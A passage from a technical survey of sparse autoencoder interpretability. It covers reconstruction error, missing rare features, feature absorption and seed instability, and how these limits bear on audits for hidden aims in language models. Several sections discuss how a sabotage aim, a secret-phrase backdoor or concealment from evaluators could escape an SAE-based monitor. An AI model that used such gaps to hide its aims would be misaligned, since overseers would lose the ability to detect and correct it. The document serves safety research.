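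Any change to the activations raises the loss somewhat. If an SAE's errors raised it more than other errors of the same size, that would suggest the SAE systematically drops things the model relies on. Wes Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested this on GPT-2 small with 2 million tokens. For each activation h, he compared the effect of replacing h with its SAE reconstruction ĥ to the effect of replacing it with a random point at the same distance, ‖h − ĥ‖, from h.

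He measured the effect mainly with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives token i the probability p_i and the altered model gives it q_i, then

KL = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions agree and grows as they move apart. Gurnee prefers it to loss recovered because loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose the original model gives that token 40% and two wrong tokens 50% and 10%, and splicing in the reconstruction swaps the probabilities of the two wrong ones. The loss doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0.64. A commenter on his post objected that changes among wrong tokens may be noise that nobody needs to explain. For a safety claim, the stricter measure seems better because an auditor wants to know what the model would do, which may differ from how the passage continues.

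Gurnee found that replacing residual stream activations with their SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing them with random points equally far from the originals. The reconstructions were shorter than the original activations, but this didn't explain the gap, because shortening the originals to match had almost no effect. Errors building up over a passage didn't fully explain it either, because the gap was still more than twofold when he altered a single token. For the outputs of attention modules, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Results varied a lot between tokens. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as a random error, while others did far more.

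Gurnee listed a bad baseline among his possible explanations. If activations varied in only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the model ignored the other 500, a random error spread over all 1,000 would have half of its squared length in dimensions that don't affect the output. For small errors, the KL divergence grows roughly with the squared length, so the random error would raise it about half as much as an equally long error confined to the 500 dimensions in use. That alone would produce a twofold gap, even if the SAE had no fault.

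Another commenter argued that Gurnee's gap could be evidence in the dictionary's favour. Later layers probably ignore small amounts of interference, and a random error is almost at right angles to every direction they read, so they filter most of it out. They don't filter out an error along a few true feature directions. A dictionary that had learned the right directions but slightly wrong strengths would therefore do more harm than random noise. Gurnee replied that the SAE errors should then stand out on nearly every token, and they didn't.

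Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, pushed the same model's activations in different directions. They found that random directions with no preferred orientation, the kind Gurnee used, disturb the model far less than random directions that match the mean and covariance of real activations. (The covariance records how much activations vary along each direction and which coordinates vary together.) They also reported that a push towards another real activation changed the predictions at a shorter distance than a push towards a matched random one.

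Their own comparison had a flaw, which Lee and Heimersheim (2024) identified a few months later in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. A push from h towards a target t follows the direction t − h, so it partly subtracts the original activation, which itself disturbs the model a good deal. An SAE's error need not include this subtraction. Lee and Heimersheim replaced t − h with the difference between two random vectors with matched covariance, or between two real activations unrelated to h, and reran Gurnee's test.

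| Error compared with the SAE's | What the comparison showed |
|---|---|
| Random direction, all equally likely | SAE errors in the residual stream do 2.2 to 4.5 times as much harm in Gurnee's test; Lee and Heimersheim confirm a large gap |
| Difference between two covariance-matched random vectors | Harm generally closer to that of SAE errors, and nearly the same at layer 6 |
| Difference between two real activations | About the same as for the matched random vectors |

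The errors therefore no longer look pathological on average, but the match varies considerably from layer to layer, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why. With the fairer baseline, the apparent extra sensitivity towards real activations also mostly disappeared, and Heimersheim added a note to the earlier report that he had become less confident in it. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) nonetheless reports further evidence that the model responds more strongly to pushes towards real activations. It also finds that adding up SAE latents, even in realistic combinations, doesn't produce activations that behave quite like real ones.

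Gurnee's gap therefore came mostly from the choice of baseline, at least in GPT-2 small. This removes one reason to think that SAEs drop unusually important content, but it doesn't make their errors harmless. They do as much harm as random errors with the same covariance as real activations, which are themselves harmful because they fall along directions the model uses. The comparison also doesn't change the compute-equivalent figures, because those measure the total loss of performance, whatever its cause.

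### Training a dictionary to preserve predictions

If squared error is the wrong target, researchers can train a dictionary to preserve the model's output instead. An end-to-end SAE learns by minimising the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the SAE spliced in. Lee and Heimersheim note that such SAEs usually preserve performance well (small KL divergence) but reproduce the activations badly (large squared error).

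That can be a sensible trade if the missing variance is noise. But the later layers might reach the same predictions through different computations from the ones they normally perform. A variant of the method discourages this by adding a penalty for errors in the later layers' activations. For a developer that wants to rule out a hidden aim, the computations matter as much as the predictions. An SAE could score well in the splicing test while its latents describe steps that the unmodified model never takes.

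## What the unexplained part of the activations contains

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs a model's activation h as ĥ, leaving an error vector, h − ĥ, on every token. What the error contains matters for a claim that a model has no hidden aim, because a feature missing from the SAE's dictionary could be that aim, while random noise could not. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error directly in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, where "dark matter" means the reconstruction error. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) uses the term for features too rare for a dictionary to learn.

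### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues tested 329 public SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope on three open models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B). They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, and dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. That left about 247,000 activations. They used 150,000 for fitting and the rest for testing.

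They first looked for a single vector a that predicts the size of the error:

a·h ≈ ‖h − ĥ‖²

These predictions reportedly accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in error size (the R²), although they were less accurate in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token itself or the activation's length, were less accurate, except in the first few layers, where the token predicted error size better.

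We would expect this if the error consisted largely of features that the dictionary hadn't learned. Suppose the missing features have unit-length directions yᵢ at right angles to each other, and each is either off or on at a fixed strength sᵢ. The squared length of the error is then the sum of sᵢ² over the active features. If a = Σ sᵢyᵢ over all the missing features, then a·(h − ĥ) equals that squared length, and so does a·h if the learned features are at right angles to the missing ones.

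Engels and colleagues then predicted the error vector itself with a matrix B:

h − ĥ ≈ Bh

The R² ranged from 15% to 72%, and was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with more active latents. The cosine similarity between Bh and h was only about 0.5, so B does more than correct for reconstructions that are too short. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but if B only corrected for that, Bh would point almost exactly along h and the similarity would be near 1.

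### Linear and nonlinear error

The matrix splits the error into two parts:

linear error = Bh

nonlinear error = h − ĥ − Bh

If an SAE always drops one direction at right angles to everything it has learned, the error is just the activation's component along that direction, and B can copy it exactly. If the SAE misjudges a feature's strength by an amount that depends on which other latents are active, no fixed matrix can reproduce the mistake. The share of variance that neither the dictionary nor the matrix explains is essentially

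FVU_nonlinear = (mean of ‖h − ĥ − Bh‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear share stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries got wider at a fixed L0. For example, a dictionary with an FVU of 30% would have a nonlinear share of 15% if B predicted half of its error. A wider dictionary with an FVU of 20% would have the same nonlinear share if B predicted a quarter of its error, so the extra latents would have reduced only the linear part. At the other layers that Engels and colleagues checked, the nonlinear share fell somewhat with width, though they had few dictionaries to compare. Raising L0 also lowered the nonlinear share.

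Large dictionaries mostly fail on the same tokens as small ones. Multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger dictionary's error well, though less well the greater the difference in size. A developer could therefore use a small dictionary to identify, with less compute, which kinds of text a large one would handle badly.

The split may also explain why O'Neill and colleagues found the error of their medical dictionaries harder to predict with a linear map. The specialised latents had probably captured linear structure that Gemma Scope's missed.

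Engels and colleagues also tested whether linear and nonlinear error differ in kind. They took an SAE whose two errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error. Descriptions of the nonlinear SAE's latents were also about 5 percentage points less accurate. These differences are modest, and both new SAEs were poor.

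Finally, they added each part of the error back to the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. Each part restored lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part can't be only noise that later layers ignore. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar result for circuits that Marks and colleagues built from SAE latents in Pythia-70m. They included the reconstruction error as an extra component of each circuit, and removing this error from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

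All these results are averages over ordinary text. A sabotage feature active on one token in 100,000 would appear only once or twice in the data used to fit B. It could be in either part of the error without noticeably changing any of the averages.

### Attempts to shrink the nonlinear part

One possible cause is a weak encoder. An SAE computes its latents in a single step and may produce a poor combination even when the dictionary allows a good one. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which builds up a good combination for each activation separately, using the same number of active latents. This cut the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear share almost unchanged.

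Engels and colleagues had more success predicting the error from other parts of the network. For layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs added to it predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the whole error. The layer-20 reconstruction itself predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but they caution that this may be misleading because the formula for that error includes the reconstruction.

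### Rival accounts of the residue

To explain these patterns, Engels and colleagues write the error as a sum of three things:

h − ĥ = unlearned features + dense part + introduced error

The dense part is whatever doesn't fit into a small number of directions, which could be noise or a more complicated code. Introduced error occurs when the SAE gets the directions or strengths of learned features wrong. One hypothesis is that linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and the dense part, and nonlinear error mostly of introduced error.

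They tested the method on artificial activations whose contents they knew. They passed the SAE's reconstructions through it again, deleting some latents to imitate unlearned features. They added noise to the input to imitate the dense part and to the output to imitate introduced error. The method's estimates correlated with the amounts of noise at 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for introduced error. But the method failed on sums of random vectors, so it seems to depend on how real features are arranged. It also hasn't shown what the dense part of a real activation contains.

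Introduced error can leave about a third of the variance unexplained, even when every feature is a simple direction and the dictionary has room for all of them. Korznikov and colleagues showed this in a simulation reviewed in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They built activations purely from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents. Two current designs explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions. In the same setting, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions.

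The possible contents have different consequences for a developer:

| Content of the error | Would a larger dictionary help? | Consequence for an absence claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned one-dimensional features | Yes, with diminishing returns | The hidden aim could be one of them |
| Parts of features with several dimensions | Perhaps not, if new latents only subdivide features already covered | The aim could be partly in the error and partly spread over many latents |
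| Dense signals | Not much, since they need latents that are active on most tokens | Information present on most tokens could be missing from the analysis |
| Nonlinear codes | No | Neither SAE latents nor linear probes would reliably reveal the aim |
| Error introduced by the SAE | No, but a better design might | No extra feature is hiding there, but the strengths of known latents are unreliable |
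| Noise | No | Harmless, provided that somebody can show it is noise |

Unlearned features are the best supported of these explanations, because the linear error shrinks as dictionaries grow. But Engels and colleagues' extrapolation suggests that some linear error would remain however large the dictionary, so unlearned features are probably not the whole explanation.

### Features with several dimensions

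In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for the days of the week form a loop, so no single direction captures position in the week. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) also reports curved shapes, or manifolds, for colours, ages and temperatures. Moving an activation gradually from the region for Wednesday to the one for Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

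The researchers trained five kinds of SAE at layer 19 and kept only dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each shape, they added latents to a partial reconstruction one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most of what was left. Three suitable directions could in principle describe a shape that fits into a three-dimensional space, but the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions. For calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade.

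A dictionary can therefore reproduce a concept well and still spread it across latents that mean little individually. Suppose a model used position along a curve to represent how closely humans are watching it. An auditor might find a dozen narrowly described latents, each covering part of the range, without noticing that together they represent oversight. Bhalla and colleagues regrouped some scattered latents by checking which fire together and which exclude each other. Their method recovered shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a previously unidentified one for uncertainty in scientific texts, but they consider the method an unreliable workaround.

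These shapes could also use up the capacity of a larger dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a choice about how to share out N latents. They assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that giving a feature n latents reduces its loss in proportion to n^(−β). If β is smaller than α, the number of features that get at least one latent grows as

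D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary with ten times as many latents covers only about five times as many features. The rest of the new latents divide common shapes into finer pieces. In one simulation where only the most common feature was such a shape, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered just 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way. When they trained SAEs on points from the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, the loss kept falling as the number of latents grew past 10,000. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. Anthropic's definition of a linear representation gives a reason to expect the second case. Under that definition, features combine by addition and a feature's intensity scales its vector. A day of the week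 could then be strongly or weakly present, which would put activations at different distances from the centre. Michaud and colleagues also found few nearly parallel latents in a Gemma model's dictionaries. If thousands of latents were crowded onto one small shape, they should point in very similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues' results suggest that real dictionaries use more latents than necessary on such shapes, but not that they use millions.

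### Dense signals

Some SAE latents are active on a large share of tokens, even though SAEs are supposed to be sparse. These dense latents reflect something in the activations themselves rather than a training failure. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). They removed from the activations the directions spanned by latents active on more than 10% of tokens, then trained a new SAE, which learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of sparse latents had no such effect.

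Many of these latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An entry of z can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some pairs track the token's position in a sentence or paragraph, which is information a model always needs. Others affect how confident the model is in its next prediction, and some at the last layers make tokens that start with a particular letter more likely.

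A group of latents in the middle layers is more troubling for a safety claim because their meaning seems to depend on the text. In one passage, a pair of them appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model along such directions and asked a language model to judge which concept each continuation matched. The judge rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it was shown examples from the same passage, but 53% to 80% when the examples came from other passages. If these latents do represent whatever the current topic is, an auditor who names them from a few striking passages will misunderstand what they do elsewhere.

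Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Dense latents are part of the reconstruction, so their existence doesn't show that the error also contains dense signals, but it makes this plausible for an SAE with a tight limit on active latents. If 20 of its 60 active latents are dense, only 40 remain for everything specific to the token. Engels and colleagues suggest giving dense content a separate low-dimensional channel, which would free the sparse latents for other uses.

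### Nonlinear codes and noise

Anthropic considers features with several dimensions manageable, because most existing methods could adapt with little change. Codes that break the rules of addition or scaling would be a much bigger problem. For example, if a direction's meaning depended on its strength, 5 could mean "this is a test" while 1 and 10 meant unrelated things. A linear probe reading that direction could separate high values from low ones, but it couldn't pick out the tests. Engels and colleagues cite work that found nonlinear features in recurrent networks (an older design that reads text one step at a time) trained on synthetic data. Their own nonlinear error isn't evidence of such codes in transformers, since an SAE can introduce nonlinear error while reconstructing ordinary features.

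It is also hard to show that the unexplained part is noise. Anthropic suspects that small variations around a curved shape may help the model distinguish neighbouring points. An analyst who keeps the loop that represents the days of the week but discards the scatter around it may lose some of the distances the model relies on.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Even a complete dictionary of features might not be enough. Under the strong feature hypothesis, everything a network represents is a direction whose meaning a person can understand in isolation. A complete dictionary would then fully describe the model, and an auditor could check its entries one by one for anything dangerous. Engels and colleagues assume only that some features are directions. They take this weaker hypothesis from Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher who argues that the evidence supports no more than that.

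Thousands of successful explanations don't establish that everything in the network works the same way. Widening the dictionary can also hide simple structure. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, six latents describe it, but a wider dictionary may learn nine latents, one for each combination. Some variables may also have no meaning outside the computation. For example, a model may use a counter to record how many times it has repeated a step, but the passages on which the counter fires may look unrelated.

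The most serious objection for safety is that a system can act on something it never represents explicitly. When a chess program chooses a move by searching many moves ahead, the reason for the choice is spread over the whole search. Similarly, a model could have many separate habits, such as leaving out certain warnings or doing careless work for certain users, that together amount to sabotage. Even a complete dictionary would then contain no latent for "sabotage".

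Proponents can answer part of this. Anthropic allows features to have several dimensions, which removes the requirement that each be a single direction. Engels and colleagues also found that they could predict an activation's squared length almost perfectly from the activation itself, as one would expect if the activation were a sum of many one-dimensional features. They call this reassuring, though a few very large directions could produce much the same result.

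The objection about unrepresented aims is harder to answer. One reply is that a model that sabotages only some tasks must distinguish them from the others, and that its decision must exist somewhere in the network before it affects the output. A probe might detect that decision even if the reasons for it are too spread out to read. But the probe would need examples of the decision, and an auditor would learn little from it about a model that had not yet encountered the situation that triggers its habits.

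## Features too rare for a dictionary to learn

As the rare sabotage example showed, a dictionary can reproduce activations well and still have no latent for a particular concept. Several general latents can also combine to reproduce an activation that represents a specific concept. Missing features are therefore a different kind of "dark matter" from reconstruction error, although the error includes any missing features that other latents don't compensate for.

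### Olah's argument from San Francisco

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, argued in Anthropic's July 2024 updates that a huge number of features were missing from the company's dictionary. Its SAE had found 13 million features in Claude, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city, and Olah supposed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places. He inferred that the model had at least two orders of magnitude more features than the dictionary, and that the missing ones were correspondingly rarer. He made a similar argument about people, since Claude could identify him but the dictionary was far from having a latent for him. He also suggested that some features might exist only to reproduce memorised text, and that these could be very numerous and almost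 never active.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) provides good evidence that a dictionary can miss things the model has learned. The researchers trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model at the time. The model could name every London borough, and tens of streets in many of them, but in the largest dictionary the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

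The inference from San Francisco to the whole model is weaker. A hundred places per neighbourhood would multiply the number of features for places, but not necessarily the number for everything else. Suppose only 1% of the 13 million latents stand for something with a hundred known parts, each with its own feature. Those parts would add 13 million features, doubling the total. A hundredfold increase would require similarly long lists of details for most subjects, which is plausible for people, books and species, but less so for punctuation or grammar.

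The most doubtful assumption is that everything a model knows about needs its own feature. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. A model could likewise represent a coffee shop with features for cafés, the neighbourhood and the words in the shop's name. A thousand features taken three at a time give 166 million combinations. The model may also store facts about the shop in its weights and retrieve them in later layers, without a separate direction for the shop. But each extra feature in a combination adds interference, so a model might do better to give frequently mentioned places their own directions.

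The London result doesn't settle this. The model could represent the missing boroughs as combinations of other features, or it could give them directions of their own that the dictionary failed to learn or that exist only at another layer. Many features could plausibly be missing, but the factor of a hundred is a guess.

### How common a concept has to be

Templeton and colleagues also measured how a concept's frequency affects its chance of having a latent. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt naming it and recorded the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description was specifically about the concept.

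Common concepts nearly always had a latent and very rare ones usually did not. If N is the number of live latents, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a latent was slightly below

f = 1/N

A latent counted as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The three dictionaries had about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million live latents, and the relation between live latents and concept frequency held for all of them. The largest had 34 million latents, but 65% were dead. By this relation, the largest dictionary would have an even chance of containing a concept that appears about once every 12 million tokens.

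Templeton and colleagues speculate that this relation comes from Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about n times rarer than the most common one. If a dictionary learned the N most common concepts, the rarest of them would then have a frequency proportional to 1/N. They estimated frequency by searching for each name in text similar to the SAE's training data, which overcounts words with several meanings, such as "lead". This text also resembled Claude's training data, so it's unclear whether rare concepts lack latents because the SAE seldom saw them or because Claude never learned features for them.

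Now take a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. With T training tokens, the expected number of appearances is T/10⁹, and if they are independent, the chance that the concept never appears is e^(−T/10⁹). Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained their dictionaries on 300 million tokens. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, normally used 1 billion and went up to 10 billion in one experiment. For training sets of these sizes, the numbers are:

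| Training tokens | Expected appearances | Chance of no appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 37% |
| 10 billion | 10 | 0.005% |

Ten appearances in 10 billion tokens are probably still too few for a dictionary to learn a concept. Gerasimov and colleagues train on batches of 8,192 tokens, so 10 billion tokens make about 1.2 million training steps, and only about ten of those would include the concept. Their procedure treats a latent as dead once it has gone more than 20 batches, or about 164,000 tokens, without firing, and then trains it to reduce whatever error remains on the current text. A latent that happened to match the rare concept would usually go thousands of times longer than that without firing, so it would probably drift towards something more common.

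Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include one for such a concept. If each feature must appear a fixed number of times in an SAE's training data, the data must grow in proportion to the number of latents, and training compute grows with the product of the two. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion would then take about 7,000 times as much compute. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, the dictionary would have about 8 trillion weights. Olah considers it a critical open question whether some variant of the method could be orders of magnitude more efficient.

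### Dictionaries trained to find rare concepts

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to make the concept more common in the training data. Suppose a corpus of 100 billion tokens mentions the concept 100 times. If a search collects all the mentions into a set of 14 million tokens, the concept's frequency rises from one in a billion tokens to one in 140,000.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) specialised a dictionary for physics. They used 9,200 tokens of physics text to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from a general web corpus, then briefly fine-tuned a general-purpose SAE on the retrieved text. To compare it with an SAE fine-tuned on the whole corpus, they listed the ten output tokens that each latent's direction promoted most. The specialised SAE's latents promoted many more of the rare tokens in physics papers. This is indirect evidence that it learned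 more rare concepts, because a latent can promote a rare word without representing the corresponding concept.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether the extra latents were useful. They trained a classifier to identify people's professions from biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so that it could rely on gender. They then removed the latents most responsible for this and tested the classifier on men and women in both professions. Its accuracy on the group it classified worst was 76.0% with a general dictionary and 88.5% with a specialised one. Retraining the classifier removed most of this advantage, giving scores of 89.0% and 89.5%. They also chose which latents to remove using labelled examples from the balanced groups, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem would not have.

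Another change was to the training objective, which normally minimises the average loss. If Lᵢ is the loss on example i, a tilted objective minimises

(1/t) · ln(average of e^(t·Lᵢ))

where a larger t gives more weight to the worst examples. If 999 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 9, the average is 1.008, but the tilted loss with t = 2 is about 5.5. In a very small language model, tilted training lowered the largest errors on rare tokens at the cost of a slightly higher average error.

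Tilting the training data toward a concept can't help if the concept never appears in the data, and retrieval needs suitable examples to start from. A developer worried about bioweapons could collect relevant text and train a dictionary on it. The developer would have no such text for a hidden aim that nobody has imagined, although a general search for deceptive behaviour might retrieve something close.

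### Common features without a latent of their own

A dictionary can lack an entry for reasons other than rarity. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with two small language models, one trained only on lists of chess moves and the other only on lists of Othello moves. Linear probes could still recover the position of nearly every piece from each model's activations. Researchers can compute the true position from the moves, so they know which properties to look for, such as a knight on f3. Chess has 768 such combinations of piece and square.

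For each property, they found the latent that detected it best and gave that latent an F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of firings that are correct) with sensitivity s:

F1 = 2Ps / (P + s)

They then averaged the best scores and called the result "coverage", although it's an average detection score, not a proportion. The highest coverage was 0.48 for chess and 0.52 for Othello, compared with 0.98 and 0.99 for linear probes. A latent that was right every time it fired would score 0.48 if it fired on only 32% of the positions with the property.

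The dictionaries did better when Karvonen and colleagues combined several latents. They reconstructed the board from all the latents that were at least 95% precise for some piece and square, and the best F1 scores rose to 0.85 and 0.95. Many latents represented a configuration, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3, so the dictionary carried the information without having one entry per piece. Rarity also didn't determine which properties had good latents. The best latent for a legal en passant capture, which is possible only immediately after certain pawn moves, scored 0.90.

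Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on L0 and loss recovered, but the larger ones had better latents for the known properties. A developer that reported only these usual scores would have missed the difference. The test is also limited because the researchers chose the properties, and the model may not represent a board the way a chess player would describe it.

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) ran a similar test on English sentences with GPT-2 small. The model reads, for example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified what the model tracks in this task, including both names and their order. Some dictionaries trained on such sentences let the researchers edit these attributes about as effectively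 as directions computed from the known answers. But SAEs tended to split a single concept into too many latents and to favour features with large magnitudes, so a weak feature could be missing even if it is common.

### Latents that fail to fire on their own concept

An auditor may find a latent for the right concept and still miss cases of it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined a latent in a Gemma model that appeared to detect words starting with S. It didn't fire on "short", although the model could identify the first letter and a linear probe could read it from the activation. A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction included some of the direction for "starts with S". Switching off this latent strongly reduced the model's ability to name the letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction,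 switching the latent off had little effect.

The sparsity penalty causes this problem, which is called feature absorption. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" have length one and are at right angles, and both features are active with strength one. Two separate latents reconstruct the activation perfectly, at a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions also reconstructs it perfectly, with strength √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use the combined latent every time and stop the general latent from firing on that word. In a simulation with four features, the SAE recovered all four when they were independent, but it learned the combined latent when one feature appeared only alongside another.

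Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and consider their measurements conservative. Absorption was more frequent in wider and sparser dictionaries. This is a problem for finding rare features by adding latents, because a new latent for a special case can stop the general latent from firing on that case.

Suppose a dictionary has one latent for concealing information and another for concealing it from an evaluator. The general latent may fail to fire whenever the specific one fires. A monitor that uses only the general latent would then miss the case its designers care about most. It would show high sensitivity when tested on ordinary examples of concealment, but that figure wouldn't apply to concealment from evaluators.

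Feature splitting is less harmful. It happens when one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, such as separate latents for upper-case and lower-case L. Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. An auditor who finds all the narrower latents can combine them. But the extra latents, like those that subdivide a curved shape, don't cover new concepts.

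### What different random seeds agree on

Two training runs can also produce different dictionaries from the same data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights. Dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across seeds. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

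The overlap gives an unreliable estimate of how many features exist. The method is the one ecologists use to estimate a fish population from how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two dictionaries each have n latents and share m, the estimate is n²/m, which is about 440,000 features for Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries. This assumes that every feature is equally likely to be learned. The estimate would be too low if some features were too rare for either dictionary to learn, and too high if the dictionaries were dividing up the same features in different ways.

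Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of the second problem in June 2026. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted two latents as matching if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in nearly all the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in almost none. Paulo and Belrose's figure of 30% may differ because the two studies used different models, places in the network and dictionary sizes.

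Removing the unstable latents had little effect on reconstruction or prediction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. The unstable latents often responded to surface details such as word fragments. Together, though, they spanned much the same region of activation space in every run. To see how this could happen, the researchers built artificial activations in which 20 features lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the plane but found different directions within it each time.

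Disagreement between seeds is therefore weaker evidence of missing features than it first appeared. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents were still unstable. Stability can also help distinguish trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, although many still had accurate descriptions.

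None of this tests Olah's argument about very rare features, because the unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average. That is nearly two million times as often as a one-in-a-billion concept, which all 96 dictionaries could miss.

### Which dangerous mechanisms would be rare

Olah suggests that very rare features matter less because of their rarity. That is reasonable for explaining average behaviour, but a safety claim may depend on a single rare feature. How much rare features matter for safety depends largely on whether a dangerous mechanism needs its own feature or can reuse common ones.

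Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, power-seeking, bioweapons and backdoors in code. People write about all of these, so a model needs to represent them to predict ordinary text. A model that lied or sabotaged code could reuse the same features. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into such latents, because a model can represent lying without lying itself. The same latent may fire both when the model summarises a spy novel and when it deceives its user.

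Other mechanisms would probably need something rarer:

| Mechanism | Features it would probably use | What a large dictionary would probably contain |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to a user | Common ones for falsehood and deception | Latents for both, with gaps from absorption |
| A backdoor triggered by the year and the type of task | Common ones in a particular combination | Latents for each part, but perhaps none for the combination |
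| A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase | A rare one for the phrase and common ones for the resulting behaviour | Latents for the behaviour, but not for the phrase |
| Recalling one obscure step in making a weapon | A rare one for the step, or a combination of chemistry features | Latents for the general subject |
| An aim acquired while training on agent tasks | Ones common in those tasks but rare on the web | A latent for the aim only if the SAE trained on similar tasks |

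These are predictions from how dictionaries treat other concepts, and nobody has checked them against a natural example of a hidden aim. The remedy may depend on why the dictionary misses the aim. Training the dictionary on agent transcripts could help with an aim that is active throughout agent work, since that aim would be rare only in other kinds of data. A larger dictionary wouldn't necessarily help with an aim represented by a combination of common features, because the current dictionary may already have every latent involved.

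The secret phrase is the hardest case for a larger dictionary. If the phrase appears 1,000 times in a training corpus of 10 trillion tokens, its frequency is one in 10 billion. Templeton and colleagues' relation implies that a dictionary would need roughly 10 billion live latents to have an even chance of including it. The behaviour the phrase sets off is easier to represent, because the model can use the same features to insert a security flaw whatever the trigger. But as with the sleeper agents, those latents would reveal the backdoor only on an input that contains the trigger. One proposal is to plant backdoors deliberately and measure how much data a dictionary needs to find them.

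## Which layers and components are examined

Examination coverage is the share of a model's sites, token positions and training stages that an analysis examines at all. A site is a place in the network where researchers can record an activation, such as the output of one MLP. A dictionary with a latent for every feature at one layer would still leave the rest of the network unexamined. Examination coverage does not measure how much a team understood of what it found.

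One dictionary covers a single one of the 60-layer model's 180 sites, and token positions and training stages multiply the total. Suppose the developer saves ten snapshots of the model during training and runs each on a task of 100,000 tokens. That produces

180 sites × 100,000 tokens × 10 snapshots = 180 million activations

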